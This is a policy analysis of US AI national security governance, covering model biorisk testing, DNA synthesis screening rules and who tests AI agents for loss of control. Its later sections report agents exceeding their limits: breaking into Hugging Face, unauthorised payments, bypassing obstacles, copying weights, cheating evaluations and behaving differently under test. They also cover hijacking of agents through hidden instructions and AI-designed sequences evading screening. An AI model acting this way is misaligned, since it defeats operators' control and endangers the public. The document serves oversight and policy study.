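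Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test their models for biological risk. The Irish Times reports that they also use software to detect and block suspicious requests, and vet users who want access to advanced capabilities. The vetting is an attempt to deal with dual-use knowledge, which serves both medicine and weapons. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity at Google DeepMind, gives the example of information that could help make either a bioweapon or a vaccine. If a company blocked all such information, it would lose many of the scientists it hopes to serve.

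A developer therefore has a commercial interest in where it sets its limits. It also sees only the activity on its own service and lacks the government's secret information about who is trying to obtain weapons. Raj Panjabi (2026) argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that voluntary safeguards are not enough. He wants clear triggers for action before there is a crisis.

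Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that develops tests of models' knowledge of virology, told The Irish Times in September 2026 that he expected a "Mythos moment" for biology and thought a serious bioweapon incident was possible within a year. The novice trial gives his forecast little support, but the cyber scheme came about only after Mythos had alarmed officials.

### CAISI's voluntary work

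Under the White House order of June 2026, the classified tests measure only "advanced cyber capabilities". Some models with dangerous biological knowledge will still reach the government through the scheme, because the leading general-purpose models tend to be good at both hacking and science. The order doesn't forbid officials to ask a covered model about pathogens, but it makes their access subject to "use" requirements, which could limit them to cyber questions. The exact terms are in the unpublished framework.

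For everything else, the government depends on CAISI's agreements with developers. With the help of the TRAINS Taskforce, CAISI could do much of what Biden wanted from the roadmap, perhaps with less delay. But CAISI has lost experienced people. Steph Guerra, who built up NIST's capacity to evaluate models for national security risks, had moved to RAND by the time she appeared on its podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026).

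One piece of the office's chemical work is public. On 28 October 2026 Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the office, by then called CAISSI. The questions cover subjects such as designing and making molecules. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the government chose chemistry when Scale asked where to begin. DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, whereas older tests mostly use openly harmful requests.

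Scale ran the test on about 30 leading models. They typically answered around half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67% right. The results on safeguards were more worrying, because models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dual-use, and they were no more likely to refuse when they rated the risk high and the benefit low.

Scale kept the questions private, which makes the scores more trustworthy. But accuracy scores measure what a model knows, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that users may not be able to turn its answers into results. To test whether they can, testers would have to compare people working with a model to people without one, which is slow and expensive.

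CAISI's budget of $10 million a year leaves little for such studies. In the autumn of 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. The British lab will also use AI to find medicines and vaccines, so the comparison is not exact.

CAISI also has no agreed next step if a test finds that a model is dangerous. It could warn the developer, as AISI would have done under NSM-25, and ask for a delay. If the developer refused, the Commerce Department might try the export controls it used against Anthropic's models in June, but it would have to justify them without a biological threshold to cite.

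## DNA orders and biological research: who does the screening

A model can supply the design of a dangerous virus, but somebody still has to make it, usually by first ordering synthetic DNA or RNA from a company that builds it to specification. The company can check both the sequence and the customer before shipping, which is called nucleic acid synthesis screening. The check works the same way whether the design came from a tested American model, an open-weight Chinese one or a published paper. It doesn't stop people from making nerve agents and other chemical weapons that don't require DNA.

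In NSM-25, Biden treated screening mainly as a subject for research, while a separate April 2024 framework covered DNA purchases. Trump ordered a replacement framework in May 2025, and the White House issued it eighteen months later.

### One order, from request to refusal

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* gives the example of a researcher who wants a protein from the smallpox virus. The virus's genetic sequence is public, so the researcher can copy the relevant part and send it to a supplier. The supplier's software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Most orders match nothing of concern, but this one would.

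A match doesn't prove bad intent, because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to want the same sequence as an attacker. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, by Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, explains that the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before filling, delaying or refusing the order.

Many of the suppliers that screen DNA orders belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common protocol based on government guidance. Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, slows some orders and occasionally forces a supplier to refuse business, so a company that skips it can take customers from companies that screen.

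### Tools, publication and guidance in NSM-25

The first of three tasks Biden assigned, due by 21 June 2025, was to support the use of AI and powerful computers to improve biosafety and biosecurity. He gave it to the Defense Department, Health and Human Services (HHS), DOE, DHS, the National Science Foundation and any other agency developing AI systems trained largely on biological or chemical data. The White House memorandum lists five kinds of work, including algorithms for screening DNA orders, tools for screening research done on computers, and medical countermeasures.

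The list also covers orders sent to cloud labs and biofoundries, which are automated facilities that run experiments for remote customers. These customers may never receive any DNA themselves, so a supplier that checks only its own buyers would check the facility but not the person behind the experiment. These facilities are becoming more capable. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that in 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of making a test protein by about 40%, although people still had to keep the laboratory running.

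The second task was for the National Science Foundation to try, by 22 April 2025, to bring research institutions and scientific publishers together to agree on voluntary standards for publishing biological and chemical models, data sets and methods. These standards matter most for biological design tools, the AI models that propose new proteins or genetic sequences, because once one is published for download, it may no longer be possible to limit who has it.

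The third task was to write guidance on the benefits and risks of *in silico* (computer-based) biological and chemical research. Three White House bodies had until 17 April 2026 to do it: the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the National Security Council staff and the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. Biden wanted them to draw on the government's existing policy for overseeing research on dangerous pathogens.

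The public documents don't show whether the agencies completed any of these tasks. NSM-25 did not require them to publish the results, and the first two tasks were worded loosely enough that agencies could complete them without producing a document. The guidance was a more definite product, but the government could have kept it internal too. NIST was working on screening. Its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes a screening programme in August 2026, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) refers to NIST's "maturing" benchmarks. However, Biden did not name NIST or the Commerce Department for the first task, so this work may not have come from NSM-25.

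Trump's Action Plan emphasizes releasing data. In AGORA's text, the White House recommends rewarding scientists who publish high-quality data sets and requiring federally funded researchers to disclose the data their AI models use, unless it is proprietary or sensitive. That exception could cover security concerns, but the entry doesn't specify who decides which biological data is sensitive. The plan's biosecurity section omits the talks with publishers, the guidance on computer-based research and screening for cloud labs, although the plan recommends investing in cloud labs elsewhere.

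### The 2024 framework and the order to replace it

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces federal screening policy from voluntary guidance, issued in 2010 and revised in 2023, to Biden's Executive Order 14110, which made screening a condition of funding. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) put that instruction into effect on 29 April 2024. Its main condition, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the preparedness office at HHS, was that anyone with federal money for life sciences research had to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from suppliers that followed the framework. Officials relied mainly on the suppliers' own statements that they complied.

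On 5 May 2025, after revoking Executive Order 14110, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", which told OSTP to revise or replace the gene synthesis screening framework and called for legislative proposals by 1 November 2025. *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the call for legislation on the grounds that the government needs clearer authority from Congress to regulate sales to buyers without federal funding.

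The Action Plan, released in July, made two recommendations on screening. The first was to require every institution that receives federal funding for scientific research to use DNA suppliers and synthesis machines with robust checks on sequences and customers, and to enforce this instead of relying on "voluntary attestation". As written, this covers more institutions than the 2024 framework, which applied only to life sciences funding. The recommendation does not specify which agency would enforce it.

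The second recommendation was for OSTP to bring officials and companies together to develop a way for suppliers to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. This could help stop customers who try several suppliers. Suppose each supplier has a 90% chance of catching a particular dangerous order, and their mistakes are independent. Someone who tried five suppliers would have about a 41% chance of getting the order past at least one of them. At least one supplier would almost certainly catch the order, but that does little good if the others never hear about it.

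### Eighteen months of uncertainty

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that OSTP's replacement came 15 months late, which puts the deadline in early August 2025. According to ChinaTalk, the delay occurred because biosecurity "largely fell off" officials' radar until the AI incidents of mid-2026 made them take the risks more seriously.

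Specialists disagreed about whether the old framework still applied in the meantime. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Trump's May order revoked the funding requirements. ASPR said in its notice only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. Writing on 2 October in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) treated the framework as still in force and warned suppliers about a change due on 13 October.

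From that date, suppliers were supposed to look beyond sequences resembling those of listed pathogens and toxins. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the framework asked them to try to screen for other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even those from organisms the government doesn't regulate. A group of agencies chosen by OSTP was to assess the science beforehand. Ram says the promised guidance had not appeared eleven days before the change.

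An order to replace a rule normally leaves it in force until the replacement arrives, which favours Ram's reading. But a university had little reason to fear penalties under a framework that the president had told OSTP to revise or replace. So there was at least a practical gap, even if the framework remained formally in force. Responsible suppliers kept screening voluntarily, as they had before 2024.

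### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). It takes effect in stages over 340 days, so the last requirements should apply from about 11 October 2027. The table compares it with the framework it replaced.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same group, including subrecipients |
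| Evidence that a supplier complies | Mainly the supplier's own statement | Use of a screener verified by NIST; a public list of approved suppliers from HHS, working with the Agriculture Department |
| Sequences of concern | Regulated pathogens and toxins, with a wider category from October 2026 | A list and algorithm maintained by NIST |
| Benchtop machines | Manufacturers should build in screening | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
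| Suspicious orders | Suppliers asked to report them | Screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI; suppliers report unresolved concerns |

A "screener" is whoever checks the sequence, which may be a separate company. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explains that manufacturers, sellers and other vendors can divide the duties among themselves as long as every duty is met. They must send orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) to a verified screener, check who the customer is and keep records for at least eight years.

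The policy penalizes buyers. According to NTI, violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control what their laboratories order, which is the enforcement the White House had called for in the Action Plan.

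The policy only partly achieves the proposed exchange of customer data. Direct reports could let the FBI notice that several suppliers have flagged the same person. But a supplier deciding whether to fill an order needs to know if another supplier has recently refused that customer, and it won't learn this from the reports unless officials pass warnings back to suppliers.

NIST has the largest share of the work. It must write the standards, verify the screeners, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test screeners and suppliers with mock attacks, all "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science*'s report on the policy, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy as calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Endy also warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. If NIST falls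 behind, the White House will have to postpone the purchasing rules or leave federally funded laboratories with too few approved suppliers.

### Sequences that the software misses

Most screening software looks for similarity to known threats. AI design tools can weaken this method because they can substantially change a protein's sequence in ways meant to preserve its function. An October 2025 study in *Science* found that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past the screening software in computer tests, according to Hindustan Times. The study did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous if made. Screening companies had written and distributed fixes before the study appeared.

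The defenders' speed is encouraging, but it depended on researchers finding the weakness first and warning the companies privately. NIST's planned mock attacks would make such searches routine. Screening for function, which the 2024 framework was due to encourage from October 2026, should in principle remain effective for longer, because a redesigned toxin still has to act as a toxin. But it is also much harder, since scientists often can't predict what an unfamiliar sequence will do.

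Sequence length is a second problem. Kevin Esvelt of MIT told *Science* that he welcomed the policy but was concerned about the exemption for pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides. Biosecurity specialists who work on screening share the concern. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that because of new laboratory techniques, gene-length screening is no longer enough on its own, and that many current protocols may be inadequate against AI agents without further fixes. Their employer, the nonprofit Sentinel Bio, has long promoted DNA screening, so their admission carries more weight than the same criticism would from an opponent.

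Monrad and colleagues respond by proposing to screen shorter pieces, secure the benchtop machines and develop algorithms that are harder to evade. They also want to preserve "strategic ambiguity", meaning that an attacker shouldn't be able to work out which suppliers are likely to let an order through. This is a reasonable reply to the common objection that one careless supplier defeats the whole system, because an attacker who has to guess may choose a careful supplier and be reported to the FBI. Still, they accept that screening may become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority.

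### Benchtop machines and other routes

A benchtop synthesizer lets a laboratory make DNA itself, without placing an order that a supplier could check. The 2026 policy puts the check inside the machine, but only in new equipment. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science* that the many machines already in laboratories remain open to misuse. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them for new ones, but doesn't require it. Monrad and colleagues believe nobody anywhere works full-time on securing these machines.

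Gronvall's wider objection is that scientists can alter existing DNA without ordering a new sequence, so checks on synthetic DNA can't catch someone who modifies a living pathogen. She therefore regards screening as necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against a natural epidemic.

Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit, is starting a programme on some of these other routes, including live pathogens, contract research companies and automated laboratories. Automated laboratories were on Biden's 2024 list, and NSM-25 had assigned the subject to federal agencies, which may also be working on it.

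### Private buyers and Congress

Trump's policy doesn't cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal research money. NTI points out that the text encourages suppliers to screen all orders but includes no way to enforce this. A supplier with many university customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, which Esvelt hopes will happen. A supplier that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. An attacker outside the universities, such as a cult or a lone biologist, would prefer that supplier, so the exemption is probably the policy's most serious weakness.

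OSTP can't fix this weakness by writing a better policy, because its leverage comes from research grants. Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar have introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers. A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August 2026 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before the current session ends in early January 2027. For the next Congress, NTI wants a combined bill that would have the Commerce Department write binding rules within a year and NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

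Compulsory screening of DNA orders has unusually broad support for an AI policy proposal. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping. Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, one of the letter's organisers.

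The signatories have commercial as well as public-spirited reasons to support the proposal. DNA companies that already screen would no longer lose business to those that don't. ChinaTalk notes that screening would cost AI companies little because the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers. These motives don't make the proposal wrong. But Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to its own advantage, among the risks. For example, large suppliers could favour requirements that small competitors can't afford.

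California is considering similar rules in Assembly Bill 1864. Gammack credits the state for acting but prefers a national law, since customers could easily route orders around rules that vary by state. Customers could similarly avoid a national law by ordering from foreign suppliers. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34%, and recommends adding screening to the US and Chinese governments' talks on AI. Supporters of a national law expect it to have some effect abroad even without an international agreement. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that suppliers unwilling to meet American standards would lose access to the largest market. That would influence only foreign companies that want American customers.

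### Watching materials instead of models

Screening DNA orders has some clear advantages over controls on AI models. It covers designs from open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, and it doesn't require officials to decide how much biology a chatbot may teach. It also happens close to the point of harm, where a supplier can ask a customer about the specific sequence they ordered, while an AI developer usually sees only a conversation.

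But screening can't replace model testing, because suppliers need to know what AI systems can do in order to defend against them. Monrad and colleagues based their warning about AI agents partly on SecureBio's tests of GPT-6 Astra before its release. Without such tests, suppliers might not learn of a new way around their software until someone exploits it. NIST now houses the government's model testers and must also verify the screeners, so its testers could warn its screening specialists about a new weakness in screening before a developer releases the model. But there is no requirement to do so in the Action Plan's biosecurity recommendations or the published accounts of the 2026 policy.

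## Autonomous behaviour and loss of control: a duty named once, then unassigned

Controls on hacking, weapons and DNA orders all target people who want to misuse a model, but a model may also do damage that nobody asked for. In NSM-25, Biden told AISI to test for part of this danger. No later presidential document publicly assigns the task to anyone, although in October 2026 the Commerce Department's testing office, the NSA and CISA jointly published advice on AI agents that act without instructions.

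Autonomy and loss of control are different problems. An autonomous system can carry out a long task without supervision, which is usually what its buyer wants. Loss of control begins when a system acts outside the direction of its developers and users and they can't readily stop or correct it. Testers measure autonomy by giving a model tools and a hard goal and seeing how far it gets on its own. They might study control by giving it an ordinary task, putting an obstacle such as a locked file in its way, and checking whether it tries to bypass the lock.

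### The wording of NSM-25

Biden's 2024 national security memorandum listed "system autonomy" among the subjects of AISI's unclassified tests. For the first round, it told AISI to assess whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether they could automate the development and deployment of other models with dangerous capabilities.

He didn't explain what makes behaviour malicious. The phrase fits both a criminal's agent that moves through a network unaided and a model that sabotages its own operator. In both cases AISI would be measuring a model's capabilities rather than its tendencies. AISI could have added tests of tendencies under the last item in the list, "other risks identified by AISI".

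The memorandum's definitions come closer to loss of control. Biden defined AI safety as reducing harm from several causes, including "failures, accidents, and unintended behavior of AI models". AISI's yearly report to the president had to summarise the findings of "AI safety assessments", so any tests of unintended behaviour belonged in it. Biden also took the term "dual-use foundation model" from Executive Order 14110, which gave three examples of what could make such a model dangerous, including the ability to evade human control or oversight by deception. AISI's guidance for developers had to address the risks of these models.

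None of this produced a specific instruction on loss of control. The guidance had to explain how to measure certain capabilities, but Biden listed only biological, chemical and cyber ones. He also told AISI to contact the developer if a model's capabilities "could be used" to harm public safety significantly, which suggests a person using them. AISI could have stretched this instruction to cover a model that misbehaved unprompted, but it wasn't required to.

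### A risk with one tester

In the 2024 memorandum, Biden ordered classified testing for cyber, nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological risks, but not for autonomous behaviour. In the public text, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) was therefore the only agency assigned to test for it.

There may be an innocent reason why no agency was assigned this duty. Under the memorandum, other agencies were to carry out classified tests "in appropriate areas of expertise", and none had experience with software that escapes its operators' control comparable to the NNSA's long experience with nuclear weapons. Most tests of autonomy also don't require classified information, since testers can watch a model work through a task in a sealed-off computer system.

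Some tests would need them, for example if the government wanted to know whether a model could get out of a classified network or avoid the tools that officials use to monitor it. The NSA's tests could have covered part of this, because the NSA had to measure how much a model speeds up an attack, and a model that hacks well without human help does speed one up. But the NSA's instructions covered only offensive cyber operations.

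In 2025, Lutnick and the White House rewrote CAISI's tasks. The NSA still had its own duty under NSM-25 to test for cyber risk, but no other agency had a public instruction to keep testing for autonomy if CAISI stopped. The memorandum's classified annex may have contained such an instruction.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related complaint about the June 2026 order. The NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. The article proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. The proposal concerns cyber tests, but the centres could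 check autonomy tests too. The article accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money.

### The documents of 2025 and 2026

The table sets out the relevant public wording in each document.

| Document | Wording closest to autonomy or loss of control | Systems it applies to | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25 | Tests of "system autonomy" and autonomous "malicious behavior" | Developers' frontier models | AISI |
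| Action Plan | Tests for "national security risks", with cyber and CBRNE weapons as examples | Frontier models | CAISI, with expert agencies |
| Action Plan | Checks for "backdoors and other malicious behavior" | Adversaries' AI systems | CAISI, with national security agencies |
| June 2026 order | A classified threshold for "advanced cyber capabilities" | Models that developers submit voluntarily | NSA director |
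| June 2026 order | Prosecution of people who use AI agents to commit crimes | Any AI system | Attorney General |
| NSPM-11 | Systems must be "steerable, and controllable" | Systems that national security agencies adopt | The agencies that adopt them |

The Action Plan's three main parts contain no recommendation to test models for autonomy. In AGORA's text of the plan, the word "autonomous" refers to drones and to a proving ground that the White House wanted at the Defense Department. The phrase "malicious behavior" appears once, in the entry on adversaries' AI. CAISI therefore has an explicit instruction to look for hidden behaviour in Chinese models, but none to look for it in American ones.

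The plan raises concern about control, but mainly as a research problem. The White House wrote that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It described this as an obstacle to using AI in defence and recommended research on interpretability and control. The plan's introduction also calls for the country to monitor emerging and unforeseen risks from AI, but doesn't name an agency to do so.

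Trump's June 2026 order mentions AI agents only in a section on crime. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents". This works when a person sends an agent to steal data, but works badly when an agent breaks in by itself during an unrelated task, because the main federal hacking law generally requires someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally.

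The order's cyber threshold indirectly covers some autonomous behaviour. A model that can plan and complete an attack alone is more capable than one that needs an expert at each step, so it would probably score higher on the NSA's tests. But the threshold would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking and still ignored its operators' limits, for example by making unauthorised payments.

NSPM-11 comes closest to describing loss of control. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. These requirements apply only to AI that the national security agencies adopt. The memorandum's references to autonomy concern autonomous weapons and other military technology.

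The requirement could still have some effect on the public versions of these models. The Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and ODNI had to submit standard test methods for national security AI by 3 October 2026. A method for checking that a model is controllable would be useful well beyond the military, and a developer that fixed a fault for the Pentagon might also fix it for everyone else. But the memorandum's public text does not require this, and the military would test the model with the tools and restrictions that soldiers use, which may differ from an ordinary customer's.

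### CAISI's work on agents

AISI tested for a form of autonomy before Trump took office. In its November 2024 evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it gave the model a set of public challenges that require an agent to improve another machine-learning model. On a scale from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the best human result), Claude averaged 57%, against 48% for the best of the other models tested. The skill tested is close to the ability to automate AI development, which Biden had listed a month earlier. CAISI's later evaluations of Chinese models included software engineering, which overlaps with that skill.

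Most of the office's published results on agents concern hijacking through hidden instructions. In January 2025, AISI reported that new attacks devised by its red team succeeded against an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. When testers repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, because a model's responses vary between attempts. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those running on leading American models.

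In January 2026 CAISI asked companies and researchers how to make AI agents secure. Its request dealt mostly with attacks on agents, but it also covered models that might pursue the wrong objectives or exploit a loophole in their instructions even though nobody had tampered with them. CAISI followed this in February with its initiative on standards for agents, and in May NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents.

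The October 2026 advice goes furthest, though its ten practices are voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that CAISSI (formerly CAISI) wrote it with CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center (formerly the AI Security Center). A group that works on monitoring and containing agents, part of NIST's industry consortium, gave feedback.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on a task or the means of human oversight. The term is broader than loss of control because it includes an action that the operator stops within a minute. It is also broader than hacking, since the agencies' examples include an agent that contacts outsiders without permission,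 makes unauthorised financial transactions or moves physical machinery in ways it shouldn't.

The agencies don't count an action as "uninstructed" if it results from an attacker hijacking the agent or from a backdoor planted in the model, so the hijacking itself isn't a control incident. Most of CAISI's published measurements therefore address a different problem from the October advice. CAISI has shown how easily outsiders can redirect an agent, but an agent that resists every hidden instruction might still go beyond its task without outside interference. The closest published work is by CAISI's researchers on agents that cheat in evaluations, since an agent that finds a way round a test has departed from what the testers wanted.

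In their advice on preparation, the agencies say developers should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their security often. Developers should give an agent only the access it needs, route its network traffic through a monitored gateway and be able to shut it down quickly. In particular, they should prevent agents from copying a model's weights or running a model where nobody is monitoring it. They should also carry out a structured risk assessment before a training run or an evaluation begins.

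The public text of NSM-25 gave the NSA and CISA no task on autonomy. They have since worked on the problem with CAISI, but they haven't taken on a duty to test models for it. NIST described the practices as progress on the Action Plan's recommendation about incident response, not on the one about evaluating frontier models. The practices are for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and they leave those organisations to find out how their own models behave.

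### The case that no agency owns the risk

The texts strongly support this view. Lutnick and the White House kept the cyber and weapons risks from Biden's list of test areas but left out autonomy. Dropping an item naturally suggests that officials no longer want the work done, or at least don't insist on it. The plan also describes CAISI's partner agencies by their expertise in "CBRNE and cyber risks", so it gives CAISI no partner for testing autonomy.

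An unassigned task is also easy to neglect. CAISI has a small budget, and the Action Plan names it in recommendations on subjects ranging from data centres to Chinese censorship. If its director had to choose between a biological test that the White House had requested and a test for loss of control that it hadn't, the director would probably choose the biological test. People outside the office might not notice, because CAISI no longer has to send the president a yearly report.

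Events in 2026 strengthened the argument. In *Out of Bounds*, a CSIS commentary, Mehta (2026) argues that the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face exposed deep flaws in the regulatory structures overseeing AI and in the laboratories' security. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) also describes failings in how the United States governs emerging risks, along with limits in the tests themselves.

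The administration's response in October fits this view. The White House task force that Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at its first meeting (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It agreed to address "model control and accountability" alongside cyber and biological risk, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports, and asked the president's council of science advisers to study all these concerns. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees, on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. None is devoted to model control, although the reporting committee will hear about some control failures.

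A request for a study doesn't prove that no agency is responsible for a risk, since the advisers are also studying cyber risk, for which several agencies already have clear duties. The request does show that by mid-October the White House regarded control of AI models as a national problem in its own right, which it had not done in the June order.

### The case that CAISI's mandate already covers it

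Supporters of this reading can point to the words "such as" in the Action Plan. The White House wrote that powerful systems may pose new national security risks "in areas such as" cyberattacks and CBRNE weapons, as well as "novel security vulnerabilities". The listed areas are examples, so they don't exclude others. The recommendation that follows is for CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for "national security risks", without any limit to those areas. An American model that broke into computers on its own initiative would be a national security risk.

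Lutnick's instructions were similarly open-ended, since he named cyber, biological and chemical risks only as examples of "demonstrable risks". In June 2025 he might reasonably have thought that loss of control was too speculative to qualify. That is much harder to argue after the break-ins of 2026, so the mandate may now cover the risk even though its wording has not changed.

CAISI has also treated the subject as part of its job. In January 2026 it asked about models that pursue the wrong objectives, and in October it helped define what counts as a control incident. Its agreements already give it access to developers' models, and its staff can set a model an ordinary task and watch what it does without a presidential order.

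A broad mandate also has a practical advantage, because CAISI can follow the technology without waiting for the president to update his wording. Biden's phrase about autonomous malicious behaviour would have poorly described an agent that broke into a company's systems only to finish its task, and a longer, more exact list might have aged worse.

The wording permits CAISI to test for autonomy but doesn't require it to, so it may stop testing if its director loses interest or developers become unwilling. CAISI has changed directors several times in 2026. Its work in October was on guidance, which doesn't show that it tests American models for uninstructed behaviour before their release.

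### The case against assigning it yet

Some would deliberately leave the duty unassigned because testers don't yet know how to measure the risk. El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story, compares AI with cars, which federal officials crash-test before publishing the data. Engineers understand what a crash does to a body, but nobody knows which laboratory task would predict how an agent will behave after weeks of work inside a company. A model may also behave better if it can tell that it is being tested.

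Rare failures make the problem worse. Suppose an agent takes a serious uninstructed action once in every 1,000 runs. Testers who watched 300 runs would have about a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If customers started a million runs a day, the failure would occur about 1,000 times a day. A small government office could easily give such a model a clean result, and the public might trust the model more than it deserved.

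On this view, developers are better placed to do the work because they have the records of how their models behave and are often the first to suffer when an agent damages the systems it runs on. They also have the October practices to follow, and the White House accord commits several of them to outside audits. Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and leader of the task force, expects ways of governing AI to develop through dialogue, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He has cited risk management at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as a model, though both have legal powers that CAISI lacks.

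Another fear is that an official test will become a licence. Trump ruled out mandatory licensing in the June order, yet OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the White House's request a few weeks later. If an agency were assigned to judge whether models are controllable, a bad result could stop a launch even though the agency had no power to forbid it. The developer would struggle to dispute the result because there is no agreed standard. Trump argues that regulation would hold the United States back in competing with China, and the task force is to consider the consequences of excessive regulation under its reported charter.

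The measurement problem is real, but it is a better argument against setting a pass mark than against giving an agency the job. NSM-25 set no pass mark for autonomy. It called for voluntary tests and a yearly judgement on whether the methods were good enough, which is a sensible way to begin when the methods are poor. If officials wait for mature tests before assigning anyone to develop them, companies with products to sell will set the schedule. The fear of licensing is a stronger objection, because the GPT-5.6 case shows that a White House request can work like an order. A rule limiting the agency to measuring and reporting would reduce that danger but not remove it.

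### Evidence that would settle the question

Much of the dispute over whether CAISI already covers the risk is about facts the government could release without embarrassing any company. NIST could publish the risks each CAISI evaluation covered, without names or results. If a good share of the tests on unreleased American models examined autonomy or uninstructed behaviour, CAISI's work matches the broad reading of its mandate. If none did, and CAISI added none after July, the broad wording has made little difference.

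The agreements with developers and the unpublished framework for covered models would also help. The agreements may list the subjects that CAISI can test. If the framework lets officials use their 30 days of access to study a model's behaviour as well as its hacking ability, the NSA and CISA may already be doing some of this work. The classified annex to NSPM-11 could also assign the task, though the public wouldn't know.

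Records of past tests can show only that someone is covering the risk for now. To make an agency responsible for the risk, an official text must name the agency, require it to test the most capable models for uninstructed behaviour, and name an official who must receive the results. The task force could propose such a text, because its report to Trump is to cover standards for advanced models. It has 120 days, which end in mid-February 2027 if counted from its first meeting.

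Congress could also assign a small part of the duty to the Energy Department by law. The ATOMIC Act, a bill written mainly to keep chatbots from explaining how to build a nuclear bomb, would have the national laboratories look for deceptive or unpredictable behaviour in advanced models while testing them for nuclear secrets.

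## Interpretability, control and robustness: who funds and leads the research

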